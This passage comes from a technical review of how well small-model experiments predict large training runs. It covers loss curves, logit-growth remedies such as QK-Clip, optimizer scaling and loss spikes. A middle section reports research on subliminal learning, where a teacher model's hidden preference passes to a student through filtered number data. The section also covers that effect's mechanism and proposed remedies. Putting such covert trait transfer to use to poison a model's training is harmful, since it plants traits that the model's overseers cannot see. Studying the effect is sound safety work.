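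Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ABRA*, extended the method to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and found scaling collapse. Their series ran from 60 million to 2 billion parameters, but they repeated runs with different seeds only for the three smallest models, up to 250 million, so the seed noise in the larger models is unknown. Among the three smallest, the spread between sizes fell to the level of seed noise within the first 15% of training and stayed there.

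*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, applies a similar test to four much larger language models, with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, all trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The team divided each model's loss by its typical value in the last 1% of training, without subtracting *L*₀, and the resulting curves nearly coincided. One of the four is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 4 billion of its 36 billion parameters on any one token, so the models that agree differ in architecture as well as size.

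### When the average loss agrees and the behaviour does not

The same four K2-Horizon models differed greatly in stability. The team counted loss spikes, defined as jumps far above the recent loss, and rollbacks, in which engineers or a monitoring program returned the run to a checkpoint earlier than the most recent one.

| Model | Spikes in the run that produced the model | Spikes in discarded stretches | Rollbacks |
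|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 billion | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion (mixture of experts) | 30 | 3 | 5 |

The 7-billion-parameter model had nearly five times as many spikes as the 32-billion one, although both were trained on the same data in the same order. The number of spikes did not rise or fall steadily with size. The matching loss curves also leave out the discarded stretches of training, where some of the worst instability occurred. A researcher who studied the 3.7-billion model because its loss curve matched would have learned little about why the 7-billion run had to be rolled back repeatedly.

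The average loss can also hide a behaviour that seldom matters for predicting text. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a skill. A model with the skill gives the right token a probability of 0.9, and a model without it gives 0.01. Their losses on that token differ by about 4.5, but their average losses differ by only 0.000045, which is too small to notice on a loss curve.

Other measures of quality may need a different series of models. Chickering and colleagues looked for the best way to divide computation between a larger model and more data. For the loss, both should grow at the same rate. For FID, a score that compares generated images with real ones, the data should grow much faster than the model. For CLIPScore, which measures how well an image fits its caption, the model should grow faster than the data. A series that keeps the best balance for loss will therefore move away from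 the best balance for the other two. Researchers studying a particular behaviour across sizes have to measure it at every size.

### Subliminal learning: one theorem for two sizes

Sometimes a theorem covers both the small and the large model directly. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in language models in 2025 and reproduced it in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. In their main experiment, they instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it produce number sequences. They filtered out anything that referred to owls, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too.

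*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and a preference for cats. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats did so in 91.1%, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers.

The theorem assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀, and that each takes one small training step. The teacher's step lowers some loss of its own, such as its error on digits. If *g* is the gradient of that loss, the teacher ends up at

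θ₀ − ε*g*

where ε is a small number. The student then trains to imitate the teacher's outputs on some input, which can be anything at all. Let *J* be the table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. For a small step, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by −ε*Jg*. If the student reduces the squared difference with learning rate η, its weights change by

δ = −ηε *J*ᵀ*Jg*

The effect on the teacher's original loss, now measured on the student, is approximately

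*g* · δ = −ηε |*Jg*|²

A squared length is never negative, so imitation either lowers the teacher's loss or leaves it unchanged. The argument does not depend on the size of the network or on what the input means. But if the two networks start from different weights, their outputs differ for reasons unrelated to the teacher's step, and the result is no longer guaranteed.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the digit experiment with 100 random seeds. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher was trained to recognize digits with the first ten. The student started from the same initial weights and was trained only on images of random noise, to copy the teacher's three spare outputs. It still classified real digits correctly 55% of the time on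 average, where guessing would give 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

These students took many training steps, which the theorem does not cover, so Kitkana and Arora tested whether its mechanism still operated. At each step they compared the direction that improved imitation with the direction that improved digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, but they pointed slightly the same way on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed this overlap from every update, imitation improved as before and digit accuracy fell to 10%. This is strong evidence that the theorem identifies the cause in the small network.

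Li and colleagues confirmed that the small network needs the shared start, as their students reached 75% with the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% with different ones. The theory predicts the same for language models, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights (recounted in Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*). The language-model test was valuable because a message hidden in the meaning of the numbers should have affected any model that could read it.

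Tang and colleagues then tested the prediction much more thoroughly and found that it held only in part. They used Pythia models, most with 160 million parameters, and varied what the teacher and student had in common. They found that some published models that were supposed to have different starting weights actually had the same ones, so they trained their own. In the table below, a run counts as a success if the student preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every comparison student did. Gains are in percentage points of probability.

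| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The lower rows contain far too many successes to be chance, so transfer does not require shared starting weights, though sharing them makes it much stronger in Pythia. In OLMo, another family of open models, transfer was strongest within a single model, but models that shared only their starting weights did no better than models that shared neither starting weights nor data.

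This finding is consistent with the theorem, which shows that a shared start is sufficient under its assumptions and does not cover other cases. But the finding also shows that the effect can arise in language models in some other way, of which the digit experiment gave no evidence. Part of the explanation may be that some numbers become more common. Tang and colleagues made artificial sequences that kept only how often the teacher used each number, and these preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

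The large experiment also fits the theorem's assumptions badly, because a teacher that is only instructed to love owls has taken no training step and has the same weights as the student. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with fine-tuned teachers, which are closer to the theorem. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific account of the case where the teacher is only instructed. It reports that the instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated the student's training data eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the preference.

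Training details matter in different ways at the two sizes. The digit experiment works with plain gradient descent, even with a single step. Blank and colleagues got the effect in language models only with algorithms that adapt the step size for each weight. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on LoRA and on the prompt, neither of which the digit classifier has. LoRA is a method of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained the whole model. One student named the wolf in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% with an empty one, close to the original model's 9%.

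Some of these conditions may be less strict than they seem. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in Pythia with plain gradient descent on all the weights, so neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer is always necessary. The difference could come from the models or the training settings, and nobody has settled which.

Researchers also disagree about what in the data carries the preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues that traced the effect to a few positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student removed most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as essentially a random network whose peculiar output patterns can convey the preference only to a student with the same internal structure. This would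 explain why sharing starting weights helps, but the strict version, in which transfer requires shared starting weights, conflicts with the results from Pythia and OLMo.

Li and colleagues argue for a closer match between the two sizes. Their theory predicts that unstructured inputs transfer more because they exercise more of the network. In the classifier, random noise worked better than real digits. In Qwen, number prompts produced the cat preference in 91% of answers, random gibberish in 63% and medical questions in 34%. The low figure for medical questions fits the theory well. The gap between numbers and gibberish fits it less well, since gibberish is hardly more structured than a list of numbers.

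The digit classifier thus shows that imitation can pass on something absent from the training examples, and it shows one mechanism for this. There is much weaker evidence that the same mechanism gives a large language model its preference for owls. Liminal training, a proposed remedy, also suggests a difference between the classifier and language models. It penalizes a student for moving away from its original outputs, heavily at first and then less and less. An earlier study found that it suppressed subliminal learning in small language models, but when Kitkana and Arora applied it to the digit classifier, accuracy only fell from 55% to 49%.

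## Evidence from remedies that work at both sizes

Testing a remedy at two sizes, as researchers did with liminal training, can be more informative than comparing loss curves, because an intervention can separate a cause from a side effect. If the attention logits and the loss always rise sharply together, the logits may be causing the failure, or something else may be causing both. A researcher can test this by holding the logits down and checking whether the loss still rises.

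### Three tests

| Test | What the researcher does | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Known remedy | Applies a remedy from the large model to the small one | The small failure responds to the same treatment |
| New remedy | Finds a remedy in the small model, then applies it to the large one | The small model predicted something nobody knew about the large one |
| Imposed cause | Gives a healthy small model the suspected cause | That cause is enough to produce the failure |

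Testing a new remedy involves a riskier prediction than testing a known one. Researchers who test a known remedy know what result they want before they build the small setting. If the remedy does nothing at first, they can change the data, the depth or the learning rate until it works, and readers may never hear about the earlier attempts. With a new remedy, the large run comes last and usually costs too much to repeat. The remedy may also fail there because the large model has other problems.

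As an example with invented numbers, suppose a known remedy works in the small model with probability 0.9 if the mechanism is the same and 0.5 if it is different. Success then multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by 1.8. Suppose also that a new remedy works in the large model with probability 0.6 if the mechanism is the same and 0.1 if it is different. Success then multiplies the odds by 6.

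The strength of this evidence also depends on how many other failures the remedy would fix. Lowering the learning rate helps with almost any training failure, so if it fixes both a small and a large model, that is almost no evidence that they had the same problem. A remedy with a narrow effect is much better evidence, especially if the researcher also tries remedies that should not work and finds that they don't.

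Imposing a cause shows that it can produce a failure, but a separate measurement is needed to show that the same cause was present in the large model.

### Two training failures in small models

Wortsman and colleagues ran a version of each test. They trained language models on web text, most of them with between a few million and 1.2 billion parameters, and studied two failures that other teams had met in large runs. The first was the growth of attention logits that Dehghani and colleagues had described. The second came from the team behind PaLM, a large Google language model, and involves the output logits *y*, which softmax converts into probabilities:

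*p*ᵢ = *e*^*y*ᵢ / *Z*, where *Z* = Σⱼ *e*^*y*ⱼ

Subtracting 100 from every output logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the exponential of each logit and their sum, *Z*, shrink by the same factor. The ordinary loss therefore does not stop the logits from all drifting up or down by the same amount. In a model with 2.4 million parameters trained at a learning rate of 0.1, the logits became very negative and the loss diverged near the end of training, whereas runs with exploding attention logits failed early.

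To bring on the failures, the team trained each model at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. They summarized the results as learning-rate sensitivity:

sensitivity = average over η of [min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ\*]

Here ℓ(η) is the final loss at learning rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training, and ℓ\* is the best loss in the sweep. The minimum caps each run's loss at ℓ₀ so that one failed run can't dominate the average. For example, ℓ₀ is about 10.4 for a model that guesses evenly among the 32,101 tokens in the team's vocabulary. If five runs end at 3.0 and two end above 10.4, the sensitivity is 2 × 7.4 / 7, or about 2.1. The sensitivity is zero whether all seven runs do equally well or equally badly, so the team recommends reading it together with the full curves.

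They then applied the remedies that the large runs had used. Qk-layernorm rescales every query and key to a standard size before the model compares them. Leaving aside some learned multipliers, each then has length √*d*, so no attention logit can exceed √*d*, which is 8 when *d* is 64. The remedy for the output logits, z-loss, adds a small penalty to the loss:

0.0001 × (log *Z*)²

The penalty keeps log *Z* near zero, which prevents the drift and the rounding errors that can come with it.

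Both remedies worked. Without qk-layernorm, the largest attention logit climbed and the loss diverged in two models, one roughly a thousand times larger than the other. Both models trained normally with it, and even a 1.2-billion-parameter model could train at a learning rate of 0.3. Sensitivity to the learning rate still rose with model size, so qk-layernorm did not remove every difference between small and large models.

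The failures also responded selectively to remedies. Qk-layernorm fixed one failure but did not prevent the other, since the models whose output logits drifted already had it. μP kept the best learning rate steady as width grew, but models still needed qk-layernorm at high learning rates. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, was less selective, because it also prevented the output-logit failure in the larger models.

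Experiments on small models also led to a correction of part of the original diagnosis. Dehghani and colleagues had seen attention collapse onto single tokens. When Wortsman and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that does not force the weights to add up to one, the attention-logit failure still occurred. Training can therefore fail without the collapse, although the collapse may still have done damage in the Google run.

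### From a threshold to a prediction

In these experiments, every model whose largest attention logit exceeded about 10,000 diverged. For each learning rate, the team fitted a curve of the largest logit against model size, using measurements from the first layer after 2,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve predicted that the next model size, 4.8 billion parameters, would cross the threshold. The team trained a model of that size without qk-layernorm. It diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value. Predicting the logit is more impressive than predicting the divergence, which could have had many causes.

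Even with a threshold, the logits might only rise alongside whatever does the harm. To check, the team rescaled the queries and keys in a 10-million-parameter network to force the largest attention logit to a chosen value. Learning got worse at around 1,000. By 10,000, the network did worse than a version with its attention and other internal layers removed, which could only predict each token from the one before it. Large logits are therefore enough to stop a small model from learning, even without a high learning rate. Because the experiment set the logits artificially, it does not explain why they grow during normal training.

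The closest thing to a new remedy in the study concerns AdamW, the most widely used training algorithm. AdamW computes the step for each weight, before multiplying by the learning rate, as

Δ = *v* / (√*u* + ε)

where *v* is a running average of the gradient, *u* is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸ by default. Dividing by √*u* is meant to give a weight a reasonable step even if its gradient is small. This stops working when gradients become as small as ε. With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸, the step is only half its intended size.

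Wortsman and colleagues noticed that gradients shrank toward the size of the optimizer's ε as models grew and as the learning rate rose, and reasoned that larger models would need a smaller ε. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.3, reducing ε to 10⁻¹⁵ lowered the loss, and raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge. This is good evidence that the trend across sizes had revealed a real problem, although few people would train a model that large at such a high learning rate.

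### Why a high learning rate can stand in for size

The largest attention logit rose with model size at a fixed learning rate, and with learning rate at a fixed model size. Training failed once the logit passed about the same value, whichever trigger had raised it. A claim that two triggers are equivalent needs this kind of evidence. Higher learning rates produce larger weights, to which attention logits are especially sensitive, but it is less clear why larger models have larger logits at the same learning rate.

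The equivalence also has limits. Wortsman and colleagues restrict their claims to slow divergence and leave out loss spikes. A high learning rate is also a poor substitute for bad data when reproducing a divergence. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) compared divergence caused by high learning rates with divergence caused by noisy data in models with 540 million parameters. With high learning rates, divergence became possible once the largest attention logit passed about 4,000. With noisy data, it became possible at about 1,800, and no run reached 4,000, even at noise levels where every run diverged. Both thresholds held across model sizes. A team whose large run diverges with logits near 2,000 should therefore check its data before trying to reproduce the divergence by raising the learning rate in a small model.

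The threshold varies between settings. Wortsman and colleagues found 10,000, against 4,000 in the noisy-data study. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a largest attention logit of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that works well. That model's extreme logits come from fixed offsets added to its queries and keys, which the models in Wortsman's study did not have. Whether a logit of 4,800 is a warning sign can therefore depend on the architecture.

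High learning rates can also cause several problems at once. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) swept the same range of rates in a 404-million-parameter model and found that, late in training, the higher rates made the output logits grow more. *Musec* (2026) reports small models that failed at the highest learning rate even with a remedy that limits attention logits. If a small model fails at a high learning rate, a researcher still has to check what kind of failure it is.

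### The remedies in frontier training runs

Both the training algorithm and the remedy had changed by 2025. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a Moonshot AI language model with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are used for each token. The model is unrelated to K2-Horizon. Its developers trained it with Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, rather than AdamW, which adjusts each weight separately. In their experiments, attention logits exploded more often with Muon than with AdamW. They could not use query-key normalization because their attention design stores keys in a compressed form and never assembles the full keys when the model is in use.

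They therefore invented QK-Clip, and called its combination with Muon MuonClip. After each training step, QK-Clip checks the largest attention logit in every head. If that logit, *S*, exceeds a threshold τ, QK-Clip multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √(τ/*S*) each. Suppose the threshold is 100 and a head reaches 400. Both sets of weights shrink by half, and since the logit depends on their product, it falls to a quarter of its value, or 100. (The version in Kimi K2 treats some parts of the query and key differently.)

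The developers first trained a 53-billion-parameter model with plain Muon, and its largest logits soon passed 1,000. They then trained Kimi K2 with a clipping threshold of 100. Its largest logits quickly rose to 100, stayed there, and began to fall on their own after about 30% of training. Only 12.7% of heads needed clipping, all within the first 70,000 steps. The run covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

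The Kimi K2 run shows that QK-Clip can control attention logits in a very large model while the model trains well. Nobody trained a second Kimi K2 without QK-Clip, so the run doesn't show that QK-Clip prevented a failure. The threshold of 100 was also far below the levels at which the models in Wortsman's study broke down. Kimi K2's developers say that logits above 1,000 usually lead to instability, but for their 53-billion-parameter run they show only that the logits grew, not that training failed.

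In a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, QK-Clip with a threshold of 30 left the loss practically unchanged. That is useful to know before an expensive run, but the small model also trained normally without QK-Clip, so the comparison tests only whether the remedy does harm, not whether it works.

The logits in Kimi K2 may have grown for a different reason than in Wortsman's models, even if that growth would have ruined Kimi K2. Its developers suspect the Muon optimizer. A step of AdamW changes a weight matrix mainly in a few directions, whereas a step of Muon changes it equally in all of them. They think this makes a step more likely to line up with a direction in which the matrix is already strong and strengthen it further. If this hypothesis is right, Kimi K2 and the small models share at most the harm that large logits do, and not the cause of their growth. A remedy that acts on the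 logits would work in both cases, so its success can't show whether the cause was the same.

Later teams have routinely adopted QK-Clip. *Motif 3* (2026) checked the logits every ten steps and raised the threshold from 100 to 200 when training moved to very long texts. Routine use shows that engineers trust a remedy, but comparing runs with and without it gives much better evidence that it works. *DriveZero* (2026) made this comparison for a transformer in a self-driving system, using a threshold of 1,000 for QK-Clip. Loss spikes appeared only in the run without QK-Clip.

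Query-key normalization has also remained in use, and its details matter. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which attention logits kept growing under Muon even though the model normalized its queries and keys jointly across all the heads in a layer. The growth stopped when the team normalized each head separately and changed nothing else.

This can happen because, when a model normalizes a layer's *H* heads together, one head can account for nearly all of the combined vector's norm. Its logits can then reach *H*√*d*, whereas separate normalization would limit them to √*d*. With 32 heads and *d* = 128, the limits are about 362 and 11, again leaving aside the learned multipliers. Wortsman and colleagues found separate normalization slightly better in their small models, which they trained with AdamW, but under Muon the remedy worked only when the heads were normalized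 separately.

The learned multipliers are another weak point, because they can grow and undo the normalization. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), which adapts normalization to the type of attention used in Kimi K2, this growth was slow and levelled off. With this method, a 400-million-parameter model had lower attention logits and fewer large gradient spikes than with QK-Clip. The growth was more worrying in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, which removed the multipliers from its queries and keys. Versions of the same remedy can therefore differ in ways that affect whether it works, and a remedy that fails to transfer between model sizes may have failed because of the version used.

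### Optimizer gains that shrink with size

An improvement can also fade gradually as models grow. Many new optimizers (training algorithms) looked much faster than AdamW in small experiments. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives in models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It defined the speed-up as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needed.

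Much of the advantage over AdamW reported in earlier work came from poorly tuned AdamW baselines. For a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. When every optimizer was carefully tuned, the best speed-up over AdamW was about 1.4 times in the smallest models and fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, benchmark scores no longer differed meaningfully, averaging 67.15 for AdamW and 66.98 for Muon. A curve fitted to the results predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but the team did not train a model of that size.

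Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected instead that the gains shrank because the new optimizers' settings became less suitable as models grew. They worked out how μP applies to these optimizers, scaled the learning rate accordingly, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. Muon and two similar optimizers then kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the gain quickly vanished when the scaling was incorrect.

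Small errors in tuning matter here because loss improves slowly with computation. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computation, enough to cancel a 1.4-fold speed-up. To limit such errors, Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters found settings that were only marginally better. They report no such search for Muon at that size, so its settings could have been further from the best. The two studies also differ in other ways, and nobody has fully reconciled them. But Qiu and colleagues' study shows that a gain that vanishes in larger models doesn't necessarily mean the optimizer's advantage exists only in small ones.

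Muon trained Kimi K2 successfully at a trillion parameters, but that doesn't show whether its speed-up over AdamW holds at that size. Measuring the speed-up would have required an equally large run with AdamW.

### Drugs that worked in rats and failed in patients

The rats under chronic mild stress are a much older example of a reproduction that passed one test and then had trouble with another. They lose interest in sugar water, and weeks of antidepressant treatment restore it, but a single dose does not. Willner also reports that drugs that do not work as antidepressants in patients do not help the rats. The model therefore does very well on the test of known remedies, and its selectivity makes that result informative. Many researchers consider the model the most valid animal model of depression.

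The rat model of depression has a worse record with new remedies. Drugs that had succeeded in the model later failed in clinical trials (Keuck 2024, *Scope Validity in Medicine*). One explanation is that only a small proportion of people diagnosed with depression have the subtype that the rats represent. The trials enrolled patients with the broad diagnosis, so a drug that worked for the subtype could have looked useless. For example, if a drug improves a depression score by 10 points in a fifth of patients and does nothing for the rest, the average improvement is 2 points. Detecting a 2-point average improvement takes about 25 times as many patients as detecting a 10-point one.

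Keuck argues that researchers should ask which patients a model is informative about before asking whether it is valid for "depression". Large training runs raise a similar problem because "divergence" covers failures caused by noisy data as well as those caused by high learning rates. A remedy for one cause could look weak across a collection of failed runs if most of them failed from the other.

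Another limitation, Willner points out, is that the rats respond to conventional antidepressants. This response helped to validate the model, but it means the rats cannot show whether a new drug will help patients who do not respond to the conventional ones. He suggests using animals that resist the usual treatments instead. He also lists several newer treatments, including ketamine and deep brain stimulation, that help both the rats and patients. In some cases the rat studies came before the clinical trials, but in others they only confirmed what doctors had already observed.

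In *Extrapolation from animal model of depressive disorders*, Lemoine argues that the difficulty with such models does not lie in how closely they resemble the symptoms or causes of depression, so making the rats more like depressed people might not help much.

### What a failed transfer shows

When a remedy works in the small model and fails in the large one, the two may have different mechanisms, or the large model may have an additional problem. The loss alone is not enough to tell these cases apart, so it helps to measure the suspected cause in the large model before and after applying the remedy.

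| Suspected cause in the large model | Result of the remedy | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Absent before treatment | Failure continues | The large model has a different mechanism |
| Present, and still present after treatment | Failure continues | The remedy did not act, so the test says little about the mechanism |
| Present, then removed by treatment | Failure continues | Another cause is at work, either alone or together with the suspected one |

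The run in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* belongs in the second row. Its attention logits kept growing despite normalization, and concluding that they were harmless would have been a mistake. The third row is the hardest to interpret. If the loss stays stable for longer than it did without the remedy, the suspected cause probably contributed to the instability. If nothing changes, the suspected cause may have been only a side effect, although a second cause that is sufficient by itself would produce the same result.

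Researchers can always blame a failed transfer on some additional obstacle, but a claim defended this way after every failure has little value. The explanation becomes credible when they identify the obstacle, remove it and find that the remedy now works. Qiu and colleagues did this for optimizers, at least up to 1.4 billion parameters, by correcting the settings and recovering the gain. For the failed antidepressants, the equivalent would be a trial restricted to patients with the right subtype of depression. The original trials did not separate those patients from the rest, so their results cannot show whether the rats were a bad model of depression or a good model of one subtype.

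## Loss spikes: one symptom with several causes

Wortsman and colleagues left loss spikes out of their claims. The loss can spike in small models for several known reasons, but nobody has yet shown that any one of them causes the spikes in the largest training runs.

### Spikes in large runs

PaLM's 540-billion-parameter version had roughly 20 loss spikes during training. According to *COPUS* (2026), the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of data that had set it off. But the data alone was not enough to cause a spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* notes that when the PaLM team replayed the same batches from different checkpoints, the spikes did not return. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) likewise reports that spikes depend on both the starting weights and the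 data order, whereas ordinary fluctuations in the loss depend only on the data order.

Later teams distinguish narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which last longer. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on a 300-billion-parameter model, warns that a wide spike can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an earlier 70-billion-parameter model by the K2 Team. The team rolled training back only for wide spikes. The vast majority of all spikes came in the first 40% of the run.

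The largest model in *K2-Horizon* has 375 billion parameters. Its loss spiked 376 times in 450,000 steps, counting the stretches of training the team later discarded, and the team rolled it back 40 times. The spikes continued late into training. In the K2-Horizon runs that held the learning rate constant, 43–67% of spikes fell in the first 40% of the run. For the smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, the figure was 91%. Its learning rate fell during training, as K2-V2's had, and the team suspects that this suppressed later spikes. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate. But Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, tried a falling learning rate in a small network and found that it mainly suppressed late instabilities.

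One episode in the 375-billion-parameter run suggests that the state of the model matters as much as the data. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from step 199,500 ten times. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. After the team rolled back to step 196,000, training passed the same point without trouble, but new spikes soon followed.

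### Steps that overshoot

Some spikes need nothing more than a learning rate that is too high for the local curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly λ*q*²/2, where *q* is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes *q* to

(1 − ηλ) *q*

If ηλ is greater than 2, each step lands farther from the minimum, on the opposite side, and the loss grows. The curvature threshold is therefore 2/η.

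*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) works through a model with only two weights that crosses this threshold and recovers. The loss is (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)²/2, which is zero wherever the two weights multiply to 1. The many pairs that do so form a valley. The curvature across the valley is *w*₁² + *w*₂², which is high where one weight is much larger than the other and lowest where both are 1. With η = 0.95, the threshold is 2.11. At weights of 1.6 and 0.4, close to where Farid started, the curvature is 2.72. The first steps from there are as follows.

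| Step | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1.16 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 0.013 |

The loss rises tenfold in two steps and then collapses, because the overshooting has moved the weights to a flatter part of the valley. Researchers call this a catapult. In Farid's run, the weights settle where the curvature is 2.01, just below the threshold.

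*The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) found catapults in deep networks as well. They begin at a learning rate of 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the curvature at the start of training. Above a second limit, about 12/λ₀ for networks with ReLU (a common choice of the fixed function φ), training diverges and does not recover. Atanasov and colleagues add that width does not affect catapults under μP, but a large γ eliminates them. A narrow network can therefore be used to study catapults in a wide one if γ is comparable.

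A catapult ends in a flatter region of the loss, so it explains a single early spike more easily than hundreds spread over a run. Another catapult can follow only if the curvature rises again. It often does so during ordinary training, because gradient descent tends to move into more sharply curved regions until the curvature is close to 2/η.

### A lag in Adam

Adam, the algorithm on which AdamW is based, can spike even if the curvature never changes. Like AdamW, it divides each step by √*u*, and it updates the running average *u* as follows, where *g* is the latest gradient:

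new *u* = β₂ × old *u* + (1 − β₂) × *g*²

With the default β₂ of 0.999, the latest gradient contributes only a thousandth of the new average.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, tested Adam on the loss θ²/2, whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Plain gradient descent converges on this loss at any learning rate below 2, but Adam's loss spiked at far lower rates. As the weight approached the minimum, the gradient shrank, and so did *u*, Adam's running average of the squared gradient. This raised the effective learning rate η/√*u*, and the loss spiked whenever that rate reached about 38, as theory predicts. Adam also averages the gradient itself, and at the usual setting of 0.9 this raises the threshold from 2 to 2 × 1.9/0.1 = 38.

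Once the effective learning rate passes the threshold, the gradient starts to grow. This would normally raise *u* and shorten the steps, but older, larger gradients still dominate the average, so *u* keeps falling. In one run, the effective learning rate crossed the threshold at step 782, but *u* did not start to rise until step 845, after the loss had spiked. Then *u* rose sharply, the steps became shorter and the loss recovered. When Bai and colleagues shortened the memory of both averages, setting β₂ to 0.5, *u* tracked the gradient and the loss only oscillated.

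They found the same pattern in transformers. In a model with about 10 million parameters, the loss spiked seven times. Each time, the curvature in the direction of the gradient, adjusted for Adam's rescaling, stayed above the threshold for several steps. They examined one spike in a 187-million-parameter language model and found the same crossing. Lowering β₂ made spikes rarer throughout training. They did not test much larger models because tracking curvature in them takes too much compute.

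Lowering β₂ does not always prevent spikes. All the K2-Horizon models used 0.95, which shortens the memory from about 1,000 steps to about 20, and they still had spikes. Raising ε, the constant added to √*u*, can also stop a spike, but it can cause a different failure. Bai and colleagues stopped a spike in a small network by raising ε to 0.1, while raising it to just 10⁻⁶ made Wortsman's largest model diverge.

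### Fast spikes and time bombs

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (October 2026) studies failures that involve the output logits in language models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained at higher learning rates than usual. Every run used query-key normalization to rule out exploding attention logits. At 1.4 billion parameters, changing the learning rate changed the kind of failure, so the learning rate a researcher uses to make a small model fail also affects which failure occurs.

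At some learning rates, the models had fast spikes, in which the loss rose abruptly and then recovered. A few tokens accounted for most of the rise. In one case the model had to complete "Commandery" after reading "Command", but gave nearly all the probability to the unrelated fragment "ible". The loss on that token was 610, whereas guessing evenly among all the tokens would have given a loss of about 11. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. When the researchers skipped high-loss batches and restored an earlier state of the optimizer, the next spike came a little later. PaLM's engineers may likewise have removed a trigger and left the underlying instability in place.

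Adding gains to the normalization layers largely eliminated the fast spikes. A normalization layer rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, and gains are learned factors that then multiply each number. In five pairs of models that differed only in whether they had gains, every model without them spiked and the rest trained smoothly. Many modern language models have gains, so a small model without them may show a type of spike that those models seldom have.

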